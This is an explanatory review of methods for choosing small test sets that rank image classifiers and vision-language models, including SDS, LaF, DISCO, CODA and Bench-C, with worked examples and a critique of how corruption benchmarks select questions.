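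Gao and Han (2019), in *Automated Testing for Deep Learning Systems with Differential Behavior Criteria*, tried it on classifiers. They trained three small networks to recognise German traffic signs and chose 1,000 test images as starting points. They left an image unchanged if the networks already disagreed on it. Otherwise, a program covered parts of the sign with dots or a rectangle until the networks disagreed.

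| Network | Accuracy on the original test images | Accuracy on the selected images |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 88.6% | 23.8% |
| LeNet-4 | 90.7% | 58.6% |
| LeNet-5 | 91.8% | 57.1% |

The gap between LeNet-1 and LeNet-5 grew from about 3 points to 33, and LeNet-4 and LeNet-5 swapped ranks. The search itself probably caused some of this. Its formula lowers one network's confidence in a category while raising the others', so a network will score worse if the search targets it more often or can lower its confidence more easily. The patches are also partly adversarial, since the program looked for changes that would cause errors.

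Gao and Han wanted images for retraining the networks and did not test any held-out models. They also describe changes to brightness, contrast, blur and weather, but the scores above are for covered signs only. They kept the original labels because a majority vote of the three networks was sometimes wrong. *Testing Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes this problem as a main weakness of differential testing, in which software engineers run several programs on the same input and look for different results. A disagreement alone doesn't show which program is at fault.

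A competition on corrupted copies of photographs would need some changes to the 2020 rules. Heavy blur or noise probably lowers many models' confidence, so an 80% threshold could leave mostly mildly damaged images, plus heavily damaged ones on which a model is overconfident. Choosing a fixed number of images at each severity would keep heavily damaged images in the test. Allowing only one copy of each photograph per pair of models would prevent one photograph of a bus from supplying five of the 30 images.

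### Controversial stimuli: images made to divide models

A search can only find disagreements that the pool contains. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, created them from scratch to find out which networks see most like people. If model A is to see a 7 and model B a 3, their score for an image is the smallest of four numbers:

- A's probability that the image contains a 7
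- 1 minus A's probability that it contains a 3
- B's probability that it contains a 3
- 1 minus B's probability that it contains a 7

If these four values are 0.90, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.90, the score is the lowest, 0.80. A program starts with random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the score. Golan and colleagues accepted images that scored at least 0.75. People can't agree with both models about such an image, so their judgement always counts against at least one.

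The first experiment compared nine models of handwritten digits. Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 controversial images, 20 for each pair of models, and in 100 ordinary ones. The ratings of a generative model, which learns what images of each digit look like instead of only learning to tell digits apart, correlated best with theirs. But on the ordinary digits alone, the models trained only to tell digits apart did better.

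The second experiment compared seven models on small photographs of objects. Golan and colleagues ran it twice, with 30 new people and a new batch of controversial images each time, and the results were virtually identical. The MAD competition lacks this check on new images. A partly generative model predicted people's judgements best overall, but VGG-16, a standard network, did best on ordinary photographs alone.

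Both experiments therefore show that models can rank differently on images made to provoke disagreement than on ordinary images. Many of the images made this way were also unrecognizable to people, especially when both models were standard classifiers. Such an image shows that both models are overconfident, but it is little help in predicting which would do better on a foggy street.

The number of images is another limit. Comparing two models requires an image for every ordered pair of categories, which is 90 for ten digits but 999,000 for ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Golan and colleagues suggest using only a sample of the combinations.

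In *DiffGAN*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024) search the outputs of an image generator instead of starting from noise. Their method doesn't need access to the models' internals, and they tested it on eight pairs of classifiers.

*Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) comes closer to the problem of image degradation. Its algorithm adjusts two small distortions of an image to maximize the differences between models in their sensitivity to one relative to the other. A developer could use this to find changes that separate a particular group of models. But the distortions need not resemble anything a camera produces, and a model can be sensitive to a change and still answer correctly.

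### CODA and DISCO

Recent methods use disagreement among many models at once. CODA, which Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025) present in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, chooses which image people should label next, then updates its estimate of which model is best. Over 26 tasks, it needed over 70% less labelling to find the best model than the previous leading method. Like the MAD competition, it aims to compare models, not to measure their error rates. Researchers have also applied the pairwise competition to text, where human judgement is expensive. *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (2024) compares eight language models, and *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) adapts the idea to reward models, which score other models' answers.

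Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, use disagreement to recover an absolute score. They start with models whose accuracy on the full test is known and give each item a diversity score. Apart from a constant factor, it is:

Diversity score = sum, over all categories, of the highest probability any model gives that category

The score is 1 if every model assigns all its probability to "bus" for an image, and 2 if some assign it all to "bus" and others to "truck". It is 2 whether one model out of 400 differs from the rest or the models split evenly, so a high score doesn't mean that the image separates strong models from weak ones. Rubinstein and colleagues also tried a measure that favours even splits, and it worked about equally well on the text benchmark MMLU.

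The justification for this approach is a proof that disagreement is the most informative signal for choosing single items. The proof assumes that no two models have the same overall score, so a model's score identifies it. An item's informativeness in the proof is therefore how well it identifies the model that is answering, not how well it ranks models by ability.

A new model runs on only the 100 items with the highest diversity. A statistical predictor trained on older models then estimates the new model's accuracy on the full test set from all the probabilities that model outputs, including those for wrong categories. Rubinstein and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with 400 classifiers. They used the classifiers published before April 2023 to choose the images and train the predictor, and held out the later ones, about 48, for testing.

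| 100 images chosen | How the score is calculated | Average error, points | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | Accuracy on the 100 | 3.03 | 0.652 |
| At random | Predictor | 0.86 | 0.944 |
| By disagreement | Predictor | 0.63 | 0.969 |

The predictor produced about 90% of the reduction in error, and choosing images by disagreement produced the rest. The table doesn't include plain accuracy on the disagreement images, so it doesn't show whether those images rank new models well without a predictor.

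DISCO also needs many older models. On MMLU, its rank correlation was 0.987 with 382 older models but only 0.844 with 30. Scoring new models directly on 100 random questions gave 0.916, so a developer with only 30 older models would have done better using random questions than using DISCO.

Rubinstein and colleagues say DISCO's main limitation is that the kinds of models being tested can change, because new designs or training methods can produce patterns of answers that the predictor has never seen. Their ImageNet test used the standard validation photographs, and a predictor trained on clean photographs learns to estimate accuracy on clean photographs. Applying DISCO to fog or blur would therefore require running the older models on the degraded images first.

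## Sample Discrimination based Selection: ranking 80 models with few labels

The MAD competition needs new labels for every pair of models, so comparing 28 models with 30 photographs per pair could take 11,340 labels. Meng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Discrimination to Boost Comparative Testing for Multiple Deep Learning Models*, tried to rank that many models with 35 to 180 labels in total. Their method, Sample Discrimination based Selection (SDS), estimates how well each image separates the models before anyone labels it.

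Sample Discrimination based Selection addresses a task called comparative testing. A developer finds dozens of models for the same job on GitHub, has plenty of unlabelled images, and wants to know which models are best on them. This differs from debug testing, which looks for a model's failures, and operational testing, which estimates its accuracy.

Meng and colleagues use three models to show that ranking, estimating accuracy and debug testing need different images. The models get four, three and two of six images right. Two of the images are enough to rank the models correctly, because the first model gets both right, the second gets one and the third gets none. But those two images give accuracy estimates of 100%, 50% and 0%, while the accuracies on all six are 67%, 50% and 33%. The best image for debug testing is one that all three models get wrong, which doesn't help rank them.

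### The five steps

Calculating the discrimination index from school testing takes correct labels, which the developer doesn't have yet, so SDS uses the models' most common answer instead:

1. Run every model on every image.
2. Take the most common answer to each image as its provisional label.
3. Count how often each model matches the provisional labels, and pick out the top 27% and bottom 27% of models.
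4. For each image, subtract the share of the bottom group that matches the label from the share of the top group that does.
5. Put the quarter of images with the highest values into a pool, draw the required number at random, and ask people to label them.

The final ranking orders the models by their accuracy on these labelled images. Drawing them at random, instead of taking the highest values, reduces the influence of a few odd images. Meng and colleagues also tried pools of 15% to 35% of the images and found no clear trend.

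Their example has four models, four images and three categories:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | star | triangle | diamond | star | 4 |
| Model 2 | diamond | triangle | star | star | 2 |
| Model 3 | star | triangle | diamond | triangle | 3 |
| Model 4 | star | star | diamond | star | 3 |
| **Provisional label** | star | triangle | diamond | star | |
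| **Discrimination** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |

With four models, each group contains only one, so Model 1 is the top group and Model 2 is the bottom group. Only Model 1 matches the label on image 1, which gives 1 − 0 = 1. Both models match the label on image 2, which gives 1 − 1 = 0.

Images 1 and 3 therefore look best. If the provisional labels are correct, these two images show that Model 2 is the weakest, but they can't separate the other three models, which get both right. Images 2 and 4 would separate them, because Model 4 fails on one and Model 3 fails on the other, but these images score zero because the index leaves out every model between the two groups.

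The provisional labels affect only which images people see. If the true answers to images 1 and 3 were "diamond" and "star", people would label them that way and Model 2 would be marked correct. SDS can therefore still work when some majority answers are wrong.

### Results on clean images

Meng and colleagues collected 80 models from GitHub for three sets of small images: 28 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 25 for Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and 27 for CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). Each set has 10,000 test images. They compared the ranking from a small labelled sample with the ranking on all 10,000 images, and repeated each experiment 50 times. The table shows the average rank correlation over six sample sizes from 35 to 180:

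| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.622 | 0.421 | 0.713 |
| CES | 0.661 | 0.487 | 0.739 |
| DeepGini with random draw | 0.612 | 0.381 | 0.221 |
| SDS | 0.720 | 0.731 | 0.867 |

CES chooses images that represent the whole set for one model. Meng and colleagues ran it for each model in turn and reported the selection that ranked the models best. A developer couldn't identify that selection without the full labels, and SDS still ranked the models better.

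On CIFAR-10, SDS reached a correlation of 0.790 with 35 labels, while random selection needed about 150 to reach 0.801. On Fashion-MNIST, SDS reached 0.578 with 35 labels, while random selection reached only 0.532 with 180. Random samples did poorly on MNIST because 22 of the 28 models had accuracies between 98.6% and 99.6%. A model that is 99% accurate makes about two mistakes on 180 random images, so the ranking depends largely on chance.

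The majority answers were also unusually accurate, matching the true labels on 99.2% of the MNIST images, 94.3% of Fashion-MNIST and 86.1% of CIFAR-10. On the last two sets, the majority was more accurate than the best single model. A developer could therefore stop after step 3 and rank the models by how often they match the majority, without labelling anything. When Meng and colleagues tested this, SDS did better only with more than about 105 labels, averaged over the three sets, so a developer with a budget of 60 labels would have done better on average by using none.

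SDS still outperformed random selection when Meng and colleagues used only four models per set. But the experiments included no held-out models and no blurred or foggy images.

### Why uncertain images ranked the models badly

The most useful result for choosing test images is DeepGini's low score on CIFAR-10. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, designed it for debug testing, to find images that one model probably gets wrong. It uses the probabilities p that the model gives to the possible categories:

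DeepGini score = 1 − Σp²

The score is the chance that two random draws from an image's category probabilities give different categories. An image with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 scores 0.64, and one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 scores 0.34, so people should check the first image sooner.

DeepGini is good at ranking the images a model gets wrong ahead of the rest. Feng and colleagues used it to sort 10,000 MNIST images for a small network, LeNet-5, and measured how early the network's mistakes appeared in the order. DeepGini scored 0.984 on a scale where 0 is the worst possible order and 1 is the best.

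Meng and colleagues drew images at random from the quarter with the highest DeepGini scores, a pool the same size as in SDS. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of labels from 35 to 180 raised the correlation only from 0.179 to 0.230, while random selection from the full set improved from 0.533 to 0.819. The pool itself therefore ranked the models differently from the full set. If small samples had been the main problem, more labels would have fixed it.

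Taking the highest-scoring images in order was even worse on CIFAR-10, with an average correlation of 0.177. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the random draw from DeepGini's pool came close to ordinary random choice, so uncertain images don't always give a bad ranking, but they gave no advantage on any of the three datasets.

Two photographs of a bus show how uncertainty and discrimination can differ. On the first, every model gives 50% to "bus" and 50% to "truck". Every model has a DeepGini score of 0.5, but the models are right or wrong by chance, so the image is a poor test of their ability. On the second, strong models give 95% to "bus" and weak ones give 95% to "truck". Every model has a DeepGini score of only 0.095, so DeepGini would choose the first photograph, even though the second separates strong models from weak ones perfectly.

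Combining the models' probabilities doesn't necessarily fix this. A common approach, similar to Albiero and colleagues' confusion score, averages all the models' probabilities and picks the images where the average has the highest entropy. Rubinstein and colleagues use a formula that splits this entropy into two parts:

Entropy of the average = average entropy of the models + disagreement between them

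If two models each give an image 50% for "bus" and 50% for "truck", the average of their predictions has an entropy of 1 bit, all of it from the models' own uncertainty. If one model is certain of "bus" on a second image and the other is certain of "truck", the entropy is again 1 bit, but all of it comes from disagreement. The two images get the same score, although only the second separates the models.

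Kay and colleagues tested this approach on 26 tasks of choosing the best model with few labels. After each of the first 100 labels, they measured how much accuracy a developer would lose by using the model that looked best so far, then added up these losses. Choosing images by the entropy of the average did worse than random choice on 14 of the tasks but far better on a few others.

### When most models share a wrong answer

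SDS relies on the majority being right often enough to put the models roughly in order. This can fail under strong corruption, because models often make the same mistakes. The correct labels added at the end may not fix the resulting errors.

Suppose eleven models read 1,000 heavily blurred digits. Three robust models are 80% accurate and the other eight are 40% accurate:

| Images | Three robust models | Eight weak models | Majority answer |
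|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | right | right | right |
| 600 | right | wrong, with five giving the same answer | wrong |
| 200 | wrong | right | right |

The robust models match the majority on only 200 images, so SDS puts them in the bottom group and three weak models in the top group. An image gets the maximum index of 1 if every model in the top group matches the majority and no model in the bottom group does, which is true of all 200 images in the last row.

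An image in the middle row qualifies only if all three top-group models are among the five that give the same wrong answer. If the five that agree are random for each image, about 107 of the 600 images qualify. Therefore, 200 images with an index of 1 favour the weak models and about 107 favour the robust ones.

The best quarter contains 250 images, all from this group of 307. On a random sample of that quarter, the weak models get about 65% right and the robust models 35%, even with perfect labels. The ranking is reversed because the weak models agree more often when they are right than when they are wrong, so images that favour them are more likely to get the highest index.

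### LaF on corrupted images

Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *LaF*, tested SDS on corrupted images alongside a method that needs no labels at all. LaF first removes the images on which all models agree, then takes the majority answer to each of the others as a starting guess. From these guesses, it estimates each model's ability. It then alternates between re-estimating the true answers and re-estimating the abilities until the numbers settle. The chance that a model gives the true answer is:

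P = 1 / (1 + exp(−αβ))

Here β is a parameter of the model and α is a parameter of the image. LaF gives more weight to models with higher estimated ability, so a few strong models can sometimes outweigh the majority. But it must first identify the strong models, and initially it can only do so by their agreement with the majority.

On ordinary test data, LaF ranked models better than SDS did with up to 180 labels. For 20 models that rate Amazon reviews, LaF's rank correlation was 0.80, while SDS's was at most 0.48. But a good overall ranking doesn't guarantee finding the best model. On a set of Java programs, LaF's rank correlation was 0.96, but it picked the wrong model as the best. It found the best model on three of seven datasets.

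For corruption, Hu and colleagues used MNIST-C and CIFAR-10-C. Both follow the design of ImageNet-C, and 30 models ran on each. Averaging the rank correlations they published for CIFAR-10-C gives:

| Method | Severity 1 | Severity 5 | All five severities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| SDS | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| LaF | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

SDS beat random choice in 60 of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity, tied in 7 and lost in 8. Its average lead was only 0.03, compared with 0.15 in the original CIFAR-10 experiment. One likely reason is that Hu and colleagues' models had a wider range of accuracy on clean images, 70% to 96% rather than 70% to 85%, so even a random sample ranked them well.

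LaF lost most of its lead at severity 5. On the most heavily pixelated images, its correlation was 0.72, below SDS at 0.88 and random choice at 0.93. LaF uses no labels, so it cannot detect when the majority of models are wrong.

The results on MNIST-C look much worse for both methods:

| Corruption and severity | Model accuracy | Random choice | SDS | LaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur, 2 | 32% to 85% | 0.94 | −0.03 | 0.97 |
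| Defocus blur, 3 | 10% to 43% | 0.90 | −0.23 | −0.02 |
| Elastic stretching, 4 | 45% to 94% | 0.94 | −0.29 | 0.97 |
| Elastic stretching, 5 | 12% to 71% | 0.96 | −0.65 | −0.45 |

LaF's failures are consistent with the majority of models being wrong. With defocus blur at severity 3, even the best model was wrong on more than half the images. At severity 5, accuracies ranged from 2% to 18%. Random guessing would get about 10% right, so the weakest models were making systematic mistakes. Hu and colleagues found that LaF mostly gave good rankings when the models' average accuracy was above 50%.

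The SDS figures are harder to trust. In two of these rows, LaF ranked the models almost perfectly from their answers alone, so the majority answers were probably good enough for SDS to start from. SDS uses the same answers and adds correct labels, yet its correlation was below zero.

Other MNIST-C figures look wrong. For frosted-glass blur at severity 3, random choice has an average correlation of −0.48. Random samples with correct labels can be noisy, but they shouldn't put models in reverse order on average over 50 repetitions. For impulse noise at severity 5, random choice has a correlation of 0.01, although the models' accuracies ranged from 17% to 89%. The data or the calculation probably contains an error, which may affect the SDS results too.

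Hu and colleagues' CIFAR-10-C results show at most that SDS loses much of its advantage when the models are already easy to rank, and that it can do slightly worse than random choice under severe noise or pixelation. They don't support the paper's stronger conclusion that SDS is sensitive to artificial changes in the data.

They also tested 20 models on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. On pictures from familiar cameras, all 20 models scored within about 1.5 points of each other, and SDS found the best one in only 2% of runs. On pictures from new cameras, the range widened to 11.5 points, and SDS found the best model in 96% of runs, compared with 66% for random choice. One model scored 75.7% on the familiar cameras and 76.8% on the new ones, while another dropped from 76.6% to 65.3%.

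These are real photographs, so the result is encouraging. The change was a new camera location, though, and not blur, noise or bad weather.

### Correcting the majority with a few labels

CODA, the method Kay and colleagues propose, also starts from a consensus of the models but uses each new label to correct it. For each model, CODA keeps a table of how often the model gives each answer for each true category, such as "truck" for a bus. It uses these tables to estimate the probability that each model is the best. It then selects the image whose label should most reduce the uncertainty about which model is best, and updates the tables with that label.

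SDS chooses all its images before seeing any true label, so it can't adapt if the models' majority vote is wrong. CODA, which does adapt, found a model within 1 point of the best with fewer than 25 labels in over half of the cases. Starting CODA without the models' consensus made its early choices clearly worse, so the majority is still a valuable first guess.

CODA can also fail when the consensus is bad. It did worse than random choice on 4 of the 26 tasks. Its worst result was on CoLA, a text task with two possible answers, one much more common than the other, where it chose a model that gave the same answer every time. Heavy fog could cause a similar failure if some models answered "road" for almost every picture. Kay and colleagues' image tasks include new cameras, new hospitals and changes from photographs to sketches, but no simulated corruption.

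A simpler method multiplies a model's probability of being the best by a fixed factor each time the model predicts a label correctly. Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues (2024), in *All models are wrong, some are useful*, tested it on over 1,500 models and 16 datasets. In the most favourable cases, it needed 94% fewer labels than the strongest competing method to find the best model, and 72% fewer to find one within 1 point of the best. Like CODA, it searches for the best model instead of ranking them all.

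### Shrinking a benchmark that already has labels

Other researchers choose small test sets to save computation rather than labels. For example, Rubinstein and colleagues' method, DISCO, cut the computation needed to test a model on MMLU by 99.3% and estimated its full score with an average error of 1.07 points. This kind of benchmark compression starts from a set with known answers, and the chosen items have to work for held-out models, which is a harder test than the one Meng and colleagues set for SDS.

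On two text benchmarks, as on the image benchmark SEED-Bench-2-Plus, the clustering method that Zhang and colleagues tested, AnchorPoints, had a higher rank correlation than random choice with 10 items but a lower one with 50:

| Benchmark | Items | Random choice | AnchorPoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10 | 0.702 | 0.739 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 50 | 0.917 | 0.840 |
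| BBH (reasoning) | 10 | 0.668 | 0.701 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 50 | 0.905 | 0.867 |

On SEED-Bench-2-Plus, random choice already outperformed AnchorPoints with 20 items. Ten selector models give only ten yes-or-no results per item, so AnchorPoints cannot distinguish many different items.

Better score estimates also don't always produce better rankings. With 50 items from SEED-Bench-2-Plus, a method based on item response theory estimated accuracy with an average error of 3.8 points, compared with 5.3 for a random sample. But the two ranked the models almost equally well, with correlations of 0.863 and 0.861, so a developer who only needed a ranking would have gained almost nothing from the more complicated method.

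Some evidence suggests that a compressed set doesn't have to resemble the full benchmark. The selection method in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* tends to select questions of medium difficulty, while the other methods the paper compares keep a broader mix. This fits the information formula in item response theory, which gives higher values to items whose difficulty matches the models' ability.

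Researchers still disagree about whether selection improves enough on random sampling to justify the effort. *BayesAME* (2026) reports that selection keeps a clear advantage when the method has detailed scores, rather than just right or wrong, and a varied set of earlier models. It also reports that highly sophisticated statistical models of the scores brought no further improvement.

For degraded images, the question is still open, because neither Zhang and colleagues' five benchmarks nor DISCO's ImageNet test includes corrupted images.

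## Bench-C: questions kept because answers change as the image degrades

Bench-C keeps a question if a model's answer changes as the image is damaged more and more severely. It evaluates each model separately, whereas Sample Discrimination based Selection and DISCO choose images by comparing models with each other. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) built Bench-C for VLMs in *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs* because most questions in existing tests get the same answer however badly the image is damaged.

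### From 4,000 questions to 849

The questions come from six multiple-choice benchmarks with about 11,000 questions in total. The benchmarks cover charts, maps and web pages (SEED-Bench-2-Plus), toy-brick puzzles, and high-resolution street and outdoor scenes, and they include general tests such as MMBench. Sui and colleagues sampled about 200 questions per task, for a pool of 4,000. Following ImageNet-C's design, they then applied 19 corruptions to every image at five severities each.

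Three small VLMs acted as selector models: Moondream2, InternVL3-1B and Ovis2-1B. Each answered every question on all 95 damaged versions of its image. For one selector and one corruption, that gives five answers, and the following formula measures how mixed they are:

Gini score = (1 − Σπ²) / (1 − 1/K)

Here π is the share of the five answers that went to one option, the sum runs over all the options, and K is the number of options. The numerator is the formula DeepGini applies to a model's probabilities on a single image. Dividing by 1 − 1/K puts questions with different numbers of options on a similar scale.

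Suppose a selector answers a four-option question A, A, B, B, C as fog thickens. The answer shares are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so Σπ² is 0.36 and the score is 0.64/0.75, or about 0.85. If the selector answers A all five times, the score is 0, whether A is right or wrong.

The question's overall score, κ, is the average of these 57 Gini scores, one for each combination of the 19 corruptions and three selectors. Sui and colleagues dropped questions with a κ of 0, and 1,750 questions were eligible for the next step. This first cut is lenient, because a question stays in even if only one of a selector's 95 answers differs from the other 94 and the other two selectors' answers never change. Its κ is then about 0.007.

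The next step adds a bonus for novelty, so that the set doesn't fill up with near-identical charts. One program turns each image into a list of numbers and another does the same for the text. A question's novelty depends on how similar it is to the average of the questions already chosen:

Novelty = 2 − (similarity of its image) − (similarity of its text)

Similarity here is the cosine, which is 1 for two lists that point the same way. If the image's similarity is 0.6 and the text's is 0.4, the novelty is 1.0. In each round, the program picks the question with the highest sum of κ and novelty, then updates the averages. It continues until every eligible question has a score. Sui and colleagues kept the 849 questions whose scores were above the mean, which correspond to 80,655 damaged images.

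The two terms have equal weights but may not have equal influence. With four options, κ can't exceed 0.96, while novelty can in principle reach 4. A question with a κ of 0.1 and a novelty of 1.2 would rank above one with a κ of 0.7 and a novelty of 0.5. Sui and colleagues show that κ is generally higher in the final set than in the pool, so it had some effect on the selection. But a question could still be in Bench-C even if the selectors' answers to it changed little.

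Selecting the questions also takes compute. The three selectors had to answer 1.14 million image-question pairs, slightly more than 13 models answer on the finished set. Because the selectors are small, this still takes much less compute than running 13 larger models on the whole pool, which would require 4.94 million answers. A random sample of 849 questions would have shortened the evaluation just as much without any selector runs.

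### What κ measures

The Gini score treats some very different patterns alike. These are the scores for one selector and one corruption, with four options:

| Answers at severities 1 to 5 | Gini score |
|---|---|
| A, A, A, A, A | 0 |
| A, A, A, A, B | 0.43 |
| A, A, A, B, B | 0.64 |
| A, B, A, B, A | 0.64 |
| A, A, A, B, C | 0.75 |
| A, A, B, B, C | 0.85 |
| A, B, C, D, A | 0.96 |

If A is correct, the third row shows the kind of failure a corruption test is meant to detect, because the model answers correctly until severity 4 and then fails. The fourth row looks more like wavering between answers, but it has the same score because the score doesn't depend on the order of the answers.

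Pure guessing scores even higher, at 0.8 on average. Σπ² is the chance that two draws with replacement from the five answers match. One time in five, both draws pick the same answer. Otherwise, they pick two independent guesses among four options, which match a quarter of the time. The expected Σπ² is therefore 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, and the expected score is (1 − 0.4)/0.75 = 0.8. The number of options cancels out, so the expected score is the same for questions with two or ten options.

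A selector that answers correctly up to severity 3 and guesses at the last two levels has an expected score of only 0.56. If all three selectors guessed independently on every image, averaging 57 scores would remove nearly all the random variation, and κ would be within a few hundredths of 0.8. The highest values of κ therefore go to questions that the selectors were guessing at from the start, rather than to questions on which corruption gradually destroys the evidence.

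Real models don't always guess at random. A VLM that can't read a chart may pick option A every time, which gives a κ of 0 and removes the question. Its answer may also change with each new pattern of noise, which looks just like random guessing. κ alone can't be used to identify these questions, because its formula uses neither the correct answer nor the model's answer on the clean image.

Leaving out the clean image also means that a serious failure under mild damage can get a Gini score of 0. This happens when a model answers correctly on the clean photograph, then gives the same wrong answer from severity 1 onward.

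κ averages how much each selector's answers vary across severities within each corruption. It doesn't measure variation across corruptions or models, although Sui and colleagues describe a high κ as a sign of both. A selector that answers A at every severity of fog and B at every severity of noise scores 0 for both corruptions. If one selector always answers correctly and the other two always give the same wrong answer, κ is again 0, although the question separates the first selector from the others. If all three selectors give the same answers, A, A, B, B, C, under every corruption, κ is 0.85, although the question doesn't separate them.

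Some questions that would separate stronger models therefore never reach the final set. Suppose a question asks about small print on a map, and all three selectors always give the same wrong answer. One larger model may read the print only when the image is clean, while another can still read it under blur. The question would separate those two models well, but its κ is 0. Madaan and colleagues saw a similar effect in text benchmarks, where questions that every weak model failed became informative for strong ones.

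Two changes would bring κ closer to its purpose. A developer could run the selectors several times on versions of an image with equally mild degradation, then subtract the resulting variation from the variation across severities. The developer could also keep only questions that at least one selector answers correctly on the clean image. Even with both changes, κ would not measure separation between models, because that requires comparing the selectors' results with each other.

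### From "discriminative power" to "responsiveness"

The paper's own description of κ changed. Sui and colleagues submitted the first version on 24 November 2025, with "a discriminative benchmark" in the subtitle, and called κ a question's discriminative power. They also weighted the results by κ:

Weighted change = Σ(κ × change in the metric) / Σκ

A question with a κ of 0.8 then counts eight times as much as one with a κ of 0.1. This gives the most influence to questions that the selectors may have guessed at. The weighting would make sense if κ measured how well a question separates models.

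The revised version, *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, makes three improvements. It renames κ "responsiveness," which describes what the formula calculates. It uses plain averages, which don't depend on the selectors a second time. It also states that the results don't estimate how often models fail under natural conditions.

In the revision, Sui and colleagues also tested how much the selection depends on any one selector. They removed each selector in turn, chose the questions again and measured the new set's overlap with the original using the Jaccard index, the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in either. The index was at least 0.710 when the 1,750 eligible questions stayed fixed, and at least 0.606 when the two remaining selectors also decided which questions were eligible.

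If both sets contain 849 questions, these figures mean that they share about 705 questions in the first case and 641 in the second. Two random sets of that size drawn from the 1,750 would share about 412, for an index of 0.32. The selection is therefore fairly stable, but the test is mild because it keeps two of the three selectors each time and the novelty term doesn't use the selectors' answers. Replacing all three with models from other developers would be a stricter test.

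The selection also changed the mix of tasks. The pool had roughly equal numbers of questions per task, but the five largest categories in Bench-C are web pages, image retrieval, maps, charts, and science and technology. About 30% of the set comes from SEED-Bench-2-Plus. Few questions involve keypoint detection, which requires locating specific points on an object, even though it depends heavily on vision. Sui and colleagues suggest that models answer those questions consistently however degraded the image is, so even hard ones may reveal little about the effects of corruption.

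A ranking on Bench-C will therefore favour models that can read small text and fine detail in degraded images. That may suit a developer of software for scanned documents, but the original balance of questions might be better for someone choosing a model to describe foggy streets.

Neither version of the paper includes the most important check, a comparison of Bench-C with 849 questions drawn at random from the same 4,000. None of the 13 models in the main results was used to select the questions, so Bench-C avoids the direct unfairness of ImageNet-A. But without a random set, there is no evidence that the selected questions rank these models more reliably than random ones would.

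Bigger gaps between models would not be enough to show that Bench-C separates them better, because leaving out questions whose answers never change widens the gaps without adding evidence. Removing ties from a comparison of two models has the same effect.

A fair test would be to run the 13 models on both Bench-C and the random set, then split each set into halves. If the models' ranking by loss agreed more closely between the halves of Bench-C than between the halves of the random set, the selection would have been worth the effort. This test needs no new labels because the questions already have correct answers.

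### Results for 13 models

Sui and colleagues tested 13 open VLMs with 6 to 16 billion parameters. The third column of the table is each model's clean accuracy minus its loss. The last column is their own measure, the Robustness Alignment Score (RAS), which also takes the models' confidence into account. A higher RAS is better.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on damaged images | Loss | RAS |
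|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.667 | 0.552 | 0.115 | −0.129 |
| Kimi-VL | 0.630 | 0.534 | 0.096 | −0.105 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 0.604 | 0.506 | 0.098 | −0.109 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 0.594 | 0.505 | 0.089 | −0.093 |
| SAIL-VL-1.6 | 0.580 | 0.517 | 0.063 | −0.082 |
| Molmo | 0.565 | 0.493 | 0.072 | −0.088 |
| Idefics3 | 0.561 | 0.467 | 0.094 | −0.110 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 0.465 | 0.416 | 0.049 | −0.059 |
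| Eagle-X5 | 0.451 | 0.382 | 0.069 | −0.085 |
| Falcon2-VLM | 0.441 | 0.401 | 0.040 | −0.067 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.428 | 0.367 | 0.061 | −0.077 |
| Monkey-Chat | 0.417 | 0.365 | 0.052 | −0.076 |
| Emu3-Chat | 0.352 | 0.311 | 0.041 | −0.059 |

The questions are hard even on clean images, where average accuracy is 52%. Across the 13 models, corruption made 23.18% of the originally right answers wrong and 10.03% of the originally wrong answers right. As shares of all answers, that is about 12% lost and 5% gained, for a net loss of 7.2 points. In total, about 17% of answers switched between right and wrong, more than twice the net loss.

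Blur and elastic stretching did the most harm, as measured by the RAS, while brightness, fog and JPEG compression did much less. In VLM-RobustBench, Saxena and colleagues also found that changes to an image's spatial structure were the most damaging. Part of this pattern in Bench-C may come from its questions, because blur removes small text from a web page long before fog does.

Qwen2.5-VL has both the best clean accuracy and the largest loss. Across the table, models with higher clean accuracy tend to have larger losses, with a rank correlation of about 0.86. Sui and colleagues suggest that more capable models rely on fine details, which corruption destroys, while weaker ones use coarser features that survive it.

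A simpler explanation is that a weak model has fewer right answers to lose and more wrong ones that might become right by luck. Suppose every model lost 23.18% of its right answers and corrected 10.03% of its wrong ones. Emu3-Chat would then lose 1.7 points and Qwen2.5-VL would lose 12.1, even though they were equally fragile. Emu3-Chat actually lost 4.1 points, which is more than this assumption predicts, and Qwen2.5-VL lost 11.5, which is slightly less.

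Emu3-Chat also starts close to chance. If guessing gets about 25% right, its starting accuracy is only 10.2 points above chance, so it couldn't have lost as many points as Qwen2.5-VL without falling below that level.

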